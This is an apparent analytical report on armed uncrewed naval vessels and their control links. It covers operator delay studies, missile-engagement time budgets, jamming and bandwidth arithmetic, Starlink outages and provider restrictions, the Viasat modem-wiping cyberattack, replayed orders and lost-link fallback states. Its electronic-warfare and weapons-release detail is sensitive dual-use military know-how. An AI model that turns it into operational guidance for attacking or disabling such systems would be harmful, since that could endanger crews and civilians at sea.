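In most experiments on delay, people steer something. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten volunteers use a joystick to drive a simulated robot along a set route as fast and as accurately as they could. The researchers delayed the joystick signal by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay increased, the volunteers drove more slowly on average and drifted further from the route. The first statistically significant change in both measures came between 200 and 300 milliseconds, but with only ten people, smaller losses at shorter delays could easily have gone undetected. The volunteers' brain activity already differed between the 100 and 200 millisecond delays, in a pattern that the researchers link to greater mental effort.

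The round trip over a geostationary link takes 480 milliseconds, well past that threshold, but experienced operators may cope better. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots each fly 12 dogfights against a computer opponent in a virtual-reality simulator, one at high speed and one at low speed for each of six round-trip delays from zero to 1.25 seconds. The pilots weren't told which delay applied. A score from −1 to +1 measured who ended up behind whom.

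A quarter-second delay made no significant difference, and many pilots didn't notice it. A delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by 0.41 in the fast fights and 0.47 in the slow ones, enough to turn an even fight into a probable loss. In preliminary trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often flew into the ground. The drop in score is more informative than the score itself, because Thirtyacre had deliberately given the pilots a better aircraft than the opponent's, and they usually kept some advantage even at the longest delay.

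Slower work tolerates more delay. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), operators controlled a robot arm that picked up samples and fitted them into a slot. In one test scenario, a round-trip delay of 1 second did not worsen performance. In another, a 2-second delay cut the success rate of the fitting step from 90 to 65 per cent, because operators felt the contact between sample and slot too late.

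*Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena* (Dougherty, Hill and Moore, 2002) is the study closest to weapons use, but it was a simulation with no human subjects. It modelled an operator aiming a drone's laser over a satellite link to keep it on a moving vehicle for a guided weapon. The target moved at 10 to 50 feet per second, or about 6 to 30 knots, which is also the range of speeds for ships. The average miss grew in proportion to both speed and delay, because the target keeps moving during the delay. At 30 knots a ship moves 15 metres in a second, so an operator who aims at the middle of a ship in a picture one second old puts the laser 15 metres behind its actual middle. That would still hit a 130-metre frigate but would miss a 10-metre speedboat.

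The simulated operator always aimed at where the target appeared to be. A practised gunner would aim ahead, and tracking software on the vessel could keep the laser on a target after the operator had picked it. With such software, delay affects only the choice of target. Delay is therefore a serious problem for someone steering an explosive boat or correcting a machine gun by hand, and much less serious for someone approving a missile shot. But none of these four studies asked people to approve or refuse a shot, so how delay affects that judgement is still a guess.

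### Stopping an incoming missile

Defence against a missile is the hardest case for a remote decision, because the enemy determines how much time there is to decide. If a USV's radar is 15 metres above the water and an anti-ship missile approaches at a height of 5 metres, the radar can first detect the missile at about 25 kilometres, using the horizon formula 4.12 × (√15 + √5). The missile would hit 84 seconds later at a speed of 300 metres a second, or 28 seconds later at 900 metres a second.

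The lower speed is realistic for a common threat. The National (2024) gives a speed of about 300 metres a second for one type of cruise missile held by Yemen's Houthi movement, which has fired this kind of weapon at ships in the Red Sea.

Some of the time is gone before anyone can decide. The figures below are round assumptions and don't describe any real system. The USV needs 8 seconds to form a reliable track and launch. Its interceptor averages 600 metres a second and has to meet the missile at least 3 kilometres out so that debris doesn't strike the vessel.

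| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 84 s | 28 s |
| Last 3 km, too close to intercept | −10 s | −3 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −5 s | −5 s |
| Tracking and launch | −8 s | −8 s |
| Left for the link and the human | 61 s | 12 s |

The best public figure for how long a person needs to decide whether to fire comes from the Red Sea. In a CBS broadcast from early 2024, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at an incoming ballistic missile. This is the time available, not a measurement of how long captains take, but four American warships had by then shot down more than a dozen such missiles, so trained crews can evidently decide within that time.

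A remote operator has enough time to authorise fire against the slower missile. If the decision takes 15 seconds and a poor satellite connection adds 2 (one second for the track to arrive and one for the order to return), 44 seconds remain, perhaps enough for a second shot if the first misses.

Against the faster one, a 9-second decision plus the same 2 seconds of link delay leaves one second to spare. A 15-second decision comes 3 seconds too late even with no link delay. A low-orbit satellite with a round trip of 0.1 seconds would give the operator 1.9 more seconds, but deciding in 9 seconds instead of 15 saves 6.

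These budgets assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne warned that small, low-flying missiles and coastal radar clutter would shorten detection range. If the USV first detects the missile at 12 kilometres, the operator and the link have 17 seconds against the slower missile. The interceptor for the faster one would have to launch before the track was ready, so no human could help, aboard or remote. Destroyers, too, can have almost no time to respond. The missile that the USS *Gravely* shot down with its Phalanx gun in January 2024 was about 1.6 kilometres away and may have been five seconds from impact, according to The National.

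Ousborne proposed more automation for crewed ships, with officers setting the rules for engagement in advance instead of trying to react to each missile. The pressure to let software fire in self-defence is therefore older than armed USVs, and a perfect link would not remove it. The American exemption for supervised defensive weapons on uncrewed vessels fits this case, but the supervision is limited because a veto has to get through in the same 12 seconds. The remote supervisor will usually do more good by switching the weapon to a safer mode before a friendly aircraft comes near.

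### What the seconds have to hold

A destroyer's crew can respond in 9 to 15 seconds partly because of the work it does beforehand. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) reports that 10 to 20 sailors are on watch in a warship's combat centre at any time. They track aircraft, ships and radio signals for hours before an attack, so when a missile appears they already know most of what else is in the sky.

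A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that fast missiles are easier to identify than drones. A missile from Yemen flies at a recognisable speed, but drones fly like ordinary aircraft, and it's hard to tell hostile ones from friendly ones. A former destroyer captain described how radar systems or watchstanders can swap the labels of two aircraft on similar courses, and how false echoes can look like something approaching the ship at 780 knots. Crews who repeatedly dismiss such echoes may eventually dismiss a real missile. The cruiser *Gettysburg* had a full crew in its combat centre when it shot down an American F/A-18 fighter during a Houthi attack in December 2024.

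A remote operator would have to make the same distinctions with fewer colleagues and only the part of the picture that the link can carry. Galdorisi writes that most of the Navy's uncrewed platforms still need a controller at all times, and the Navy wants to reduce that burden. But an operator who oversees several vessels, and turns to one only when it raises an alarm, has to work out what is happening before deciding anything.

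On merchant ships this can take minutes, including the walk to the controls, according to a survey by Wróbel and colleagues that *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites. A naval operator at a console would surely be faster, but one who had to be fetched would arrive after both missiles had hit.

Several attacks at once make this worse. If there are 61 seconds to respond, the link takes 2 and each decision takes 15, one operator could deal with three missiles aimed at three different vessels, but not a fourth. If the missiles travel at 900 metres a second, the operator could deal with only one.

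### Attacking a ship

An attack on a ship usually leaves far more time. A missile needs about a minute and a half to reach the frigate 15 nautical miles away. Another round assumption is that the missile's seeker can find the frigate anywhere within 5 kilometres of its predicted position. In the worst case, the frigate turns just after the USV's last report and leaves the predicted position at 30 knots, taking 5 minutes and 25 seconds to get 5 kilometres away. Subtracting the missile's flight time leaves nearly four minutes to send the evidence, make the decision and return the order.

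A two-second satellite delay takes up less than one per cent of those four minutes, but sending a 4-megabit photograph over a 28.8 kbps link would take more than half of them.

If the USV keeps tracking the frigate, the operator has almost no deadline. The operator approves the target, and the software adds its latest position at launch. The operator could take half an hour to look at several photographs and ask a superior. The frigate may cut that time short by sailing out of range, or by finding the USV and firing first. If it fires first, the operator faces the defensive problem, with its time limit of 61 or 12 seconds.

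The National Academies gave a similar range of required delivery times for messages guiding weapons already in flight, from milliseconds when ships cooperate to shoot down a missile to tens of seconds when the messages only update the position of a slow target.

### Delay and interruption

Engineers can measure a steady delay and design around it, for example with a display that shows the operator where the target will be when the order arrives. But during an interruption, the operator doesn't know how long it will last and so can't tell whether to wait, try another link or give up.

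A rough calculation suggests that outages add more to the average delay than signal travel time does. Inmarsat Government advertises 99.9 per cent availability for its satellite network, which still allows almost nine hours of outage a year. If each outage lasts an hour, an order sent at a random moment has a one in a thousand chance of meeting one, and would then wait half an hour on average. That averages 1.8 seconds across all orders, nearly four times the geostationary round trip. But the delay would fall entirely on about one order in a thousand, which would probably arrive too late to matter.

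Deliberate jamming is worse than a chance outage because an enemy can choose when it happens. Dougherty and colleagues cite a warning that jamming a drone's link for a few seconds could be enough if the operator is aiming and firing at the time. The operator's own equipment can add to the delay. Tong said that drone crews who encountered interference had to switch satellite links by hand, which took time, whereas the modem in his company's demonstration switched almost instantly.

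The consequences depend far more on the kind of shot than on the satellite's height. A 30-second gap would barely delay the attack on the frigate, but it is longer than the faster missile takes to fly from the horizon to the ship.

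## How are links to ships at sea jammed, overloaded or cut?

A radio link usually degrades before it fails. A degraded link still works, but slowly, intermittently or with errors. A link is lost when there is no usable contact for longer than a set time. Navies choose that time in advance so that they don't treat every brief gap as an emergency, since a boat rolling in a swell may lose its satellite connection for a second or two many times a day.

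Most failures look the same to the operator, who sees the picture freeze. The cause could be an enemy transmitter, too many boats on one network, a software fault at a company or a government decision. It helps to know which, because the failure can last from seconds to weeks depending on the cause.

### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver uses. A satellite link has one receiver on the vessel and another on the satellite. Jamming the vessel's receiver blocks incoming orders, and jamming the satellite's receiver blocks the pictures the vessel sends. Either can stop a remote shot, because the operator needs the pictures to decide whether to fire and the vessel needs the order before it can.

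Distance helps protect a ship in mid-ocean from jamming. Its antenna sits only a few metres above the water, so a jammer on land or on another ship has to come within a few tens of kilometres to reach it directly. A geostationary satellite is more exposed, because about two-fifths of the Earth's surface has a line of sight to it, usually including some of the enemy's own territory. However, a satellite that receives only through narrow beams is much harder to jam from outside them.

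The vessel loses its advantage close to a hostile coast. Ukraine's experience on land suggests what it could face there. In May 2024, as Russian troops attacked north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian soldiers found that their Starlink connections had become extremely slow, and officials in Kyiv blamed new Russian jamming methods. Still, Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) describes the terminals as resistant to jamming over three and a half years of war.

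### Why the picture goes first

Jamming often slows a link instead of stopping it. The American mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a channel has a highest possible data rate:

*C = B* log₂(1 + *S*/(*N* + *J*))

*C* is the data rate in bits per second and *B* is the width of the channel in hertz. *S* is the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver, *N* that of the natural noise and *J* that of the jamming. The table applies the formula to a channel 1 MHz wide. The order is now 1,000 bits long instead of the 360 counted earlier, which leaves generous room for error correction.

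| *S*/(*N* + *J*) | Highest data rate | Order, 1,000 bits | Cropped photograph, 40 kilobytes | Full photograph, 500 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 Mbps | 0.25 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
| 1 | 1 Mbps | 1 millisecond | 0.3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 0.07 | 98 kbps | 10 milliseconds | 3 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 0.001 | 1.4 kbps | 0.7 seconds | 3 minutes 42 seconds | 46 minutes |

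If a link's ratio of signal to noise plus jamming is 15 without jamming, it falls to 0.07 when the jamming arrives about 14 times as strong as the signal. By then the link can no longer carry useful video, but it can still carry an order in about 10 milliseconds, so the operator can order the vessel to fire at a target they can no longer see.

Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a London defence think tank, says in its *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that the antennas on sea drones help operators guide the craft and view video to classify targets. At 98 kbps the link can still carry the guiding commands, but the operator loses the video.

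An order to fire can sometimes be sound without video. Warship crews mostly shoot at tracks on a display, and reports on a hundred contacts need less than 2 kbps. If the operator identified a frigate on camera at noon and the vessel has tracked it without a break since, an order at 12:10 may be sound. It is much less sound if the track broke, or if two ships passed close together and the software swapped their labels. The operator would then want a new photograph, and a cropped one takes only three seconds to send at 98 kbps.

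Shannon's formula gives a link's maximum data rate, and real radios fall short of it. A modem that can't switch to a slower, more robust mode may deliver nothing at a signal-to-noise ratio where one that can would still carry orders. Jamming may also affect only one direction, blocking the order to fire even though the vessel's pictures arrive perfectly.

### Making a jammer work harder

One defence is an antenna that receives mainly from one direction. If the jammer is off to the side and its noise comes in a thousand times weaker, the data rate in the example above rises from 98 kbps back to 3.7 Mbps. Some flat antennas can also point a blind spot at the jammer. The antenna has to stay pointed at the satellite while the vessel pitches and rolls, which is harder on a speedboat than on a 60-metre ship. It also helps little if the jammer is in line with the satellite.

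Frequency hopping is the other classic method. Sender and receiver jump together between, say, 100 channels in an order that only they know. If an enemy spreads the jamming over all 100, only a hundredth of its power falls on the channel in use, and the rate recovers to 2.5 Mbps. Concentrating the jamming on one channel spoils one hop in a hundred, which error-correcting codes can repair. However, frequency hopping requires a much wider slice of radio spectrum.

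These methods protect only signals that reach the receiver. They do not help when a network is overloaded, a network crashes or an account is closed, and these problems have caused the best-documented failures at sea.

### Overload

The Navy tested uncrewed boats with flying drones in California in April 2025. According to MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report that draws on internal Navy documents, Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several systems at once took so much data. The Navy's safety report on the tests says that reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also cites problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from the American satellite operator Viasat.

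Crowding hurts suddenly. In the simplest model of a queue, where messages arrive at random, the average wait before sending is

*w = t × u*/(1 − *u*)

where *t* is the average time it takes to send one message and *u* is the share of the link's capacity in use. If the typical message is a photograph that takes one second, the wait is 1 second at half load, 9 seconds at 90 per cent and 99 seconds at 99 per cent. A network can therefore work well with eight boats and badly with nine.

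Boats send pictures to the operators, and operators send orders back. Starlink uses separate frequencies for the two directions, so heavy picture traffic need not delay an order. Silvus makes mesh radios, which pass on messages for one another over a shared channel. On that channel, an order can get stuck behind pictures unless the software sends it first. Giving orders priority and cropping pictures are both simple measures. It is hard to say whether either would have prevented the problems in the April tests, because Reuters does not report the number of vehicles, the amount of data, or exactly what went wrong with the Silvus and Viasat equipment.

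### One fault, two dozen boats

In August 2025 a global Starlink outage cut off about two dozen Navy USVs during a test off California. The vessels drifted, and the test stopped for almost an hour. MarineLink also reports that intermittent connection problems with no clear cause had disrupted another series of Navy tests in the preceding weeks. The Navy uses Starlink to connect small vessels, including boats from two American builders, BlackSea and Saronic.

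No enemy was involved, but the episode shows how sharing a network makes it more likely that every boat loses its link at once. If each of 24 boats had its own independent link that was out of service one thousandth of the time, the chance of finding all 24 cut off at a given moment would be one in 10⁷², or effectively zero. If all 24 use a single network with the same reliability, the chance is one in a thousand. A navy may buy many boats so that it can tolerate losing some of them, and a shared network partly removes that advantage.

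Ukraine was exposed to the same weakness a few weeks earlier, when Starlink went down along the entire front for about two and a half hours on the night of 24 July 2025. Thousands of working satellites were still overhead. Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, blamed the outage on a failure of the internal software that runs the core network (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*).

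The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications* quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who wrote that units had flown combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. His account is at least some evidence that soldiers under pressure don't always stop when they lose video, though he didn't say how the missions went or how the crews chose their targets.

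Brovdi called for more varied connections, which can reduce the time a ship spends without a link. A network that is down one thousandth of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Two such networks that fail independently are both down for about 32 seconds a year. The gain shrinks if the two share an antenna mast, a power supply or a ground station, or if the same enemy is attacking both.

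Availability figures don't show whether an outage disconnects every boat at once. The July and August outages lasted roughly three and a half hours in total, so with no other faults that year, a supplier could truthfully have advertised Starlink as available 99.96 per cent of the time, even though the navy's boats had all stopped together.

### Cyberattack

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to Viasat's KA-SAT satellite. According to Viasat, the attackers entered through a badly configured remote-access system on the ground, reached the part of the network that manages modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. The satellite was unharmed. The United States, Britain and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia.

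It is unclear how much the Viasat attack hurt Ukraine's army. Viktor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications and later said that the satellite service had mainly been a backup to landlines. For an armed USV, the method of wiping modems' memory is more worrying than the result in Ukraine. Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems to its distributors, but a wiped modem on a ship with nobody aboard would stay out of action until someone came alongside with a new one, unless the designers had fitted a spare of a different make.

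An attacker inside the network might also try to send an order instead of blocking one. The authentication code in the message should stop a forged order. But if the attacker recorded a genuine order and sent it again an hour later, it would carry a valid code, so the vessel also has to check the time in the message and refuse an order it has already carried out. Even good cryptography can't stop an intruder from deleting every message.

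### When the provider says no

SpaceX can switch off service by area, by account or by speed. A network needs each terminal's approximate location to serve it, so software can easily disconnect terminals beyond a line on the map.

Ukraine's first big sea-drone attack on Sevastopol ran into such a line on the night of 16 September 2022. The explosive boats lost their Starlink connection 70 kilometres from the target, according to participants' account in Euromaidan Press' *UP* (2024). At 30 knots they still had more than an hour to go, and they were beyond the horizon, out of reach of any radio mast on the Ukrainian coast.

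The participants say that the connection stopped abruptly. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, denies having shut it off. According to DW, he says the company refused a Ukrainian request to activate service at Sevastopol because it feared complicity in a major act of war. In either case, the boats had no connection. The difference matters to planners because they can find a fixed coverage boundary in advance by sending one boat ahead, but they can't test for a decision the provider hasn't made yet.

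SpaceX restricted Starlink early in 2026 to help Ukraine. Russian drone units had started using it to hit moving vehicles deep behind the front, so SpaceX limited how fast a terminal could move and stay connected, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals* reports that Russia also fitted terminals to boats. Ukrainian units could stay connected at higher speeds through special accounts with Starshield, the more secure version that SpaceX developed for governments and armed forces.

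The exemption failed during the night of 14 October 2026. Connections dropped at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the unit and the craft, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that some drones flying at 110 to 120 km/h lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, and that at least one unit cancelled missions. Normal service returned on 24 October. By 12 November Ukrainian units were again reporting disruptions, and the next day President Zelenskiy said that speed limits applied along the whole front, according to The Straits Times' *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (2026). Zelenskiy said in an interview that the limits were still in force on 24 November, according to The New Voice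 of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*.

Who gave the order is still in dispute. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decides on any limits. Two US officials and one Western official told Reuters that the instruction came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official said that the president had never made such a request, and administration officials told the news site Axios that the government didn't control SpaceX. Kirill Lyukov, who heads the drone department of a Ukrainian charity that equips troops, suspected political pressure but told Militarnyi that a software glitch was also possible.

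Germany reportedly pays for Ukraine's Starshield contract, which runs until April 2027. Neither Ukraine nor Germany controlled the service.

The October limits would have affected ships much less than aircraft. No large USV reaches the 72 km/h (39-knot) limit. Some of Ukraine's small sea drones can briefly exceed it, so the limit could have cut off an explosive boat just as its operator was steering it into the target. Ukrainian units' public complaints concerned flying drones and vehicles. Limits by area, like the one at Sevastopol, are a bigger danger to ships.

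Ukraine has since looked for a second supplier. According to a social media post that Axe (2026) reproduces in *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement*, Ukraine has adopted an Israeli satellite system for strikes on Russian refineries. If so, Ukraine has gained a second network but also given a second foreign government some influence over its strikes. Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, report that other militaries are also scrambling for alternatives.

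The United States Navy is in a different position, because Musk says its own government controls Starshield. A president who disconnected the Navy's ships would be using authority already held as commander-in-chief. But the Navy does depend on one company's competence and goodwill. In 2024 Mike Gallagher, then a member of Congress, accused SpaceX of withholding service from American troops in Taiwan, possibly in breach of contract. SpaceX disputed this. In October 2026 Musk said that commercial Starlink, as distinct from Starshield, was for civilian or defensive purposes and not for offensive operations. A navy that sends firing orders over the commercial service would want a contract that permits offensive use.

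SpaceX would be difficult to replace at present. Clayton Swope of the think tank CSIS told Reuters that without Starlink the US government would have no global network of low-orbit communications satellites. Amazon agreed in April 2026 to buy the satellite company Globalstar for $11.6 billion, but SpaceX was still far ahead. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, responded to the concern by saying that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems". That is probably true of the department as a whole, but it is less reassuring for small boats, because the April 2025 tests used equipment from three suppliers and the Navy's report found fault with all of them.

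### Satellites as targets

A state that can't jam a satellite might try to damage it. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in a 2021 test. In autumn 2026, the Russian satellite Cosmos 2612 manoeuvred close to a radar satellite of ICEYE, a company whose images Ukraine uses, but did not attack it. *Space Force chief* (Harper, 2026) reports that General Douglas Schiess, the head of the US Space Force, read the approach as a message about what Russia could do. The United States had announced in September that it has weapons in orbit too, without saying what kind.

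Shooting down a satellite does less damage to a network that has many. The American military's main jam-resistant network, AEHF, has six geostationary satellites, and the loss of one would leave a serious gap. Starlink has more than 10,000, so an enemy who shot down a hundred would remove less than one per cent. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable far more, including satellites belonging to the attacker and its allies.

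Ground stations are often easier for attackers to reach than satellites, as the Viasat attack showed. Laser links between satellites help because they can carry traffic to a ground station on another continent.

### Losing the controlling ship

If a USV takes orders by direct radio from a destroyer, one hit on the destroyer can remove the operator, the officer with release authority, the radar picture of the target and the antenna. A fire or power failure on the destroyer can also cut off the USV, even if the destroyer stays afloat.

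Another ship can take over only if it already has the right cryptographic keys and control software, a recent position for the USV, a signal path to it, and someone aboard with authority over its weapons. The common control software that the Navy has been developing for its ships and shore centres addresses only the software requirement. The Navy does not appear to have published a rule on who takes over from whom.

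Distance complicates the handover. Two antennas of the heights used earlier have a line of sight of about 18 nautical miles. A fleet that expects missile attacks spreads its ships out so that one enemy sighting doesn't reveal them all, so a USV near one destroyer may be out of direct reach of the next. The destroyer taking over then has to use a satellite or an aircraft to reach the USV, perhaps while the enemy is jamming both.

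### Silence by choice

Sometimes the vessel's own side cuts the link to avoid detection. An enemy with suitable receivers can take a bearing on any radio transmission, and two bearings from different places give a position. Companies now sell the locations of ships' radios and radars, measured by satellite. Navies therefore order periods of radio silence, which they call emission control, and a USV that streams video all day can break the silence of the group it sails with.

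Transmitting can also interfere with a ship's own receivers. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, the British destroyer *Sheffield* was using its satellite link when Argentine aircraft approached. By most accounts, the transmission interfered with the receiver that should have warned the crew of the aircraft's radar, and an Exocet missile hit the ship. The crew made other mistakes, so the link was only part of the cause.

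A vessel keeping radio silence can still receive orders, because listening doesn't reveal its presence. Navies have long broadcast messages to submarines that don't answer. A commander can do the same with a silent USV, but won't know whether an order arrived, and so sends it several times. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in a thousand. The USV needs to recognise the copies as one order, or it may fire more than once.

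Radio silence suits a ship used as a remote magazine, because its target data come from elsewhere, but a vessel that searches alone has to transmit to show anyone what it has found. Short bursts make it harder to detect, and a small cropped photograph takes only a tenth of a second to send at 4 Mbps. A narrow beam aimed at a satellite is also harder to intercept than a signal sent in all directions. An ordinary Starlink terminal transmits regularly to keep its connection, so a ship using one has to disconnect to stay silent.

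### What is left in the middle of the Pacific

Shephard quotes Admiral Caudle's remark about crossing 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. The remark applies to fuel and repairs as much as to radio, but such distances make radio links hard to maintain.

Two relay aircraft at 10,000 metres can link to each other across about 824 kilometres, and each can reach a ship or a shore antenna about 420 kilometres away. To carry a signal over 5,000 nautical miles (9,260 kilometres), a navy would need at least 12 of them in the air at once, plus replacements on the way, and no navy would keep that up for long. A single aircraft or drone between a destroyer and a USV a few hundred kilometres apart is far more practical, and it is much closer to the ships than a satellite. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so with the same transmitter and antennas, a signal from 300 kilometres away arrives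 about 14,000 times as strong as one from geostationary orbit. However, an enemy can shoot the relay down, and the relay's transmissions may help the enemy locate the ships below.

High-frequency radio needs no satellite, but it does need large antennas. Its signals, between 3 and 30 MHz, bend back to Earth in the upper atmosphere and can cover about 3,000 kilometres in one bounce. A standard channel carries from 75 bits per second to 9.6 kbps, and newer wide channels carry up to 240 kbps in good conditions. The upper atmosphere changes with the time of day and solar activity, so the best frequency at noon may be useless at midnight. Modern sets search for a working frequency automatically. An enemy thousands of kilometres away can pick up the transmission, which is a much bigger problem when the vessel replies than when a shore station sends an order.

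Protected military satellites combine frequency hopping with narrow beams to resist jamming. AEHF carries data at rates from 75 bits per second, for users under heavy jamming, up to about 8 Mbps. Its terminals are expensive, and many other users, including nuclear forces, also need its capacity. The terminals therefore seem more likely to go on a large missile-carrying USV than on every speedboat.

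The table compares these paths, using the 1,000-bit order and the 500-kilobyte photograph. The rates are rough and apply to one user in good conditions, except for the lowest AEHF rate.

| Path | Data rate | Order | Photograph | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEHF, lowest rate | 75 bits per second | 13 seconds | 15 hours | Few satellites, scarce capacity |
| AEHF, highest rate | 8 Mbps | under 1 millisecond | 0.5 seconds | Same, and less resistance to jamming |
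| Starlink, vessel to satellite | about 10 Mbps | under 1 millisecond | 0.4 seconds | One company, common software |
| Relay aircraft with a tactical data link | 200 kbps to the vessel, 10 Mbps from it | 5 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds | Fuel, enemy fire |
| High-frequency radio, standard channel | 9.6 kbps | 0.1 seconds | 7 minutes | Changing atmosphere, easy to overhear |
| High-frequency radio, wide channel | 240 kbps | 4 milliseconds | 17 seconds | Same, and needs a clear stretch of spectrum |

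Each of these links can deliver an order within seconds when it is working. Only Starlink, a relay aircraft and AEHF at its faster data rates can also carry enough video for an operator to find and identify the target through the vessel's cameras.

### The case for living with Starlink

Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the Navy should accept the risk. Starlink is cheap, commercially available and works nearly everywhere, and Clark told Reuters that "you accept those vulnerabilities because of the benefits you get". A small boat's realistic alternative is often a worse link or none, so even with occasional hour-long outages, Starlink may keep the operator in touch with the boat far more of the time than anything else the Navy could afford to install.

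The argument is good for surveillance, where an hour's gap means losing an hour of pictures, but weaker for weapons. The outages of 2025 came at random, whereas an enemy who finds a way to disrupt the network will save it for the day of a battle and may cut off every boat at once. Clark's reasoning also depends on the boat's value. A navy can accept losing a few speedboats that drift for an hour, but a ship with 16 or more missile tubes is expensive to lose and dangerous to leave unattended.

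The Navy could use more than one link, with Starlink for video and a high-frequency or protected satellite receiver as a backup for orders, which need only a few bits per second. If Starlink failed, the operator could still order the vessel to fire, hold fire or go home, but would have to decide whether to fire based on what they saw before the video stopped.

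## What can an armed vessel be set to do when contact is lost?

Designers can give an armed USV separate instructions for where to go and what it may do with its weapons after its last link fails. For example, a vessel might sail on for days with its launchers locked, or stay still and shoot at anything that comes near.

### How the vessel notices

An operator may have nothing to send for an hour, so silence doesn't prove that a link has failed. The controller's equipment therefore sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the vessel, and if the timer runs out, the vessel's software treats the link as lost. The vessel also sends heartbeats back, because a link can fail in one direction and still work in the other.

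A short timer causes false alarms. Suppose the controller sends one heartbeat a second, interference destroys one in ten at random, and five misses in a row count as a lost link. Each vessel would average 0.9 × 0.1⁵ × 86,400, or about 0.8, false alarms a day, and thirty vessels would average about 23 in total. Requiring ten misses in a row cuts this to one false alarm per vessel in about 350 years. In practice, missed heartbeats come in bunches, because a wave that blocks the antenna blocks several in a row, so a sensible timer is longer than this arithmetic suggests.

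With a long timer, the vessel carries on under old instructions while nobody can reach it.

| Timer | Distance covered at 20 knots | Past interruptions long enough to set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 51 metres | Starshield dropouts of October 2026; Starlink outages of July and August 2025 |
| 1 minute | 620 metres | Both Starlink outages |
| 10 minutes | 3.3 nautical miles | Both Starlink outages |
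| 1 hour | 20 nautical miles | July 2025 outage only |

A navy can set a shorter timer for weapons than for movement. Holding fire for three seconds does little harm, but turning for home whenever a swell hides the satellite would ruin the mission. The vessel can't wait for a timer before defending itself. With a one-minute timer, it would still be treating the link as working when the faster missile in the earlier example hit it, 28 seconds after crossing the horizon. Permission to shoot down missiles would have to apply before the vessel had declared the link lost.

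A heartbeat signal is only a few dozen bits long, so it can get through jamming that stops pictures. A better test of the link also measures data rate, delay and errors. The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* recommends checking a link against stated requirements and putting the ship into a planned fallback state when necessary. The code, which took effect in July 2026, is voluntary and excludes warships, but it covers many of the same engineering problems.

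Radio silence needs its own rule, because otherwise every vessel under emission control would report an emergency. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises designers to make uncrewed systems distinguish a planned loss of contact from an unexpected one. If an unexpected loss lasts longer than a set time, the guide recommends a "safe state". An operator could, for example, tell the vessel to expect the next signal at 14:00, and the vessel would start the timer then. A programme may depart from this advice if it records its reasons.

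### Where the vessel goes

The simplest response is to stop. The two dozen Navy boats that lost Starlink in August 2025 drifted until the connection returned. A stopped boat can't carry its weapons towards anyone, but it is an obstacle and an easy target. In another Navy test off California, in July 2025, a software fault stalled one boat and a second boat ran into it. A vessel can't anchor in deep water, so a one-knot current would carry it 24 nautical miles in a day.

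Loitering, which means circling or holding position under power, suits short interruptions. It uses fuel, and a badly chosen pattern can be hazardous. The US Department of Defense gives the example of an uncrewed boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat switched to its preset safe state and spun in circles until the fuel ran out. A remote shut-off switch would have been better, although it would need a working link.

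Large military drones are usually set to return to base. A Reaper that loses its link flies a stored route towards a place where its crew can regain contact or land it. The stored plan covers only the flight, and launching a missile still takes a command from the crew. Return plans can fail, as one did in August 2010 when a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from following its return procedure, and it flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control through a second control station.

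Returning home is harder for a USV that sailed from a carrier group, because the group has moved. The vessel can instead head for an agreed rendezvous point where another ship can reach it by direct radio. The US Department of Defense recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points and change them during a mission. But a vessel under jamming may have lost satellite navigation as well as its link, and could miss the rendezvous by miles.

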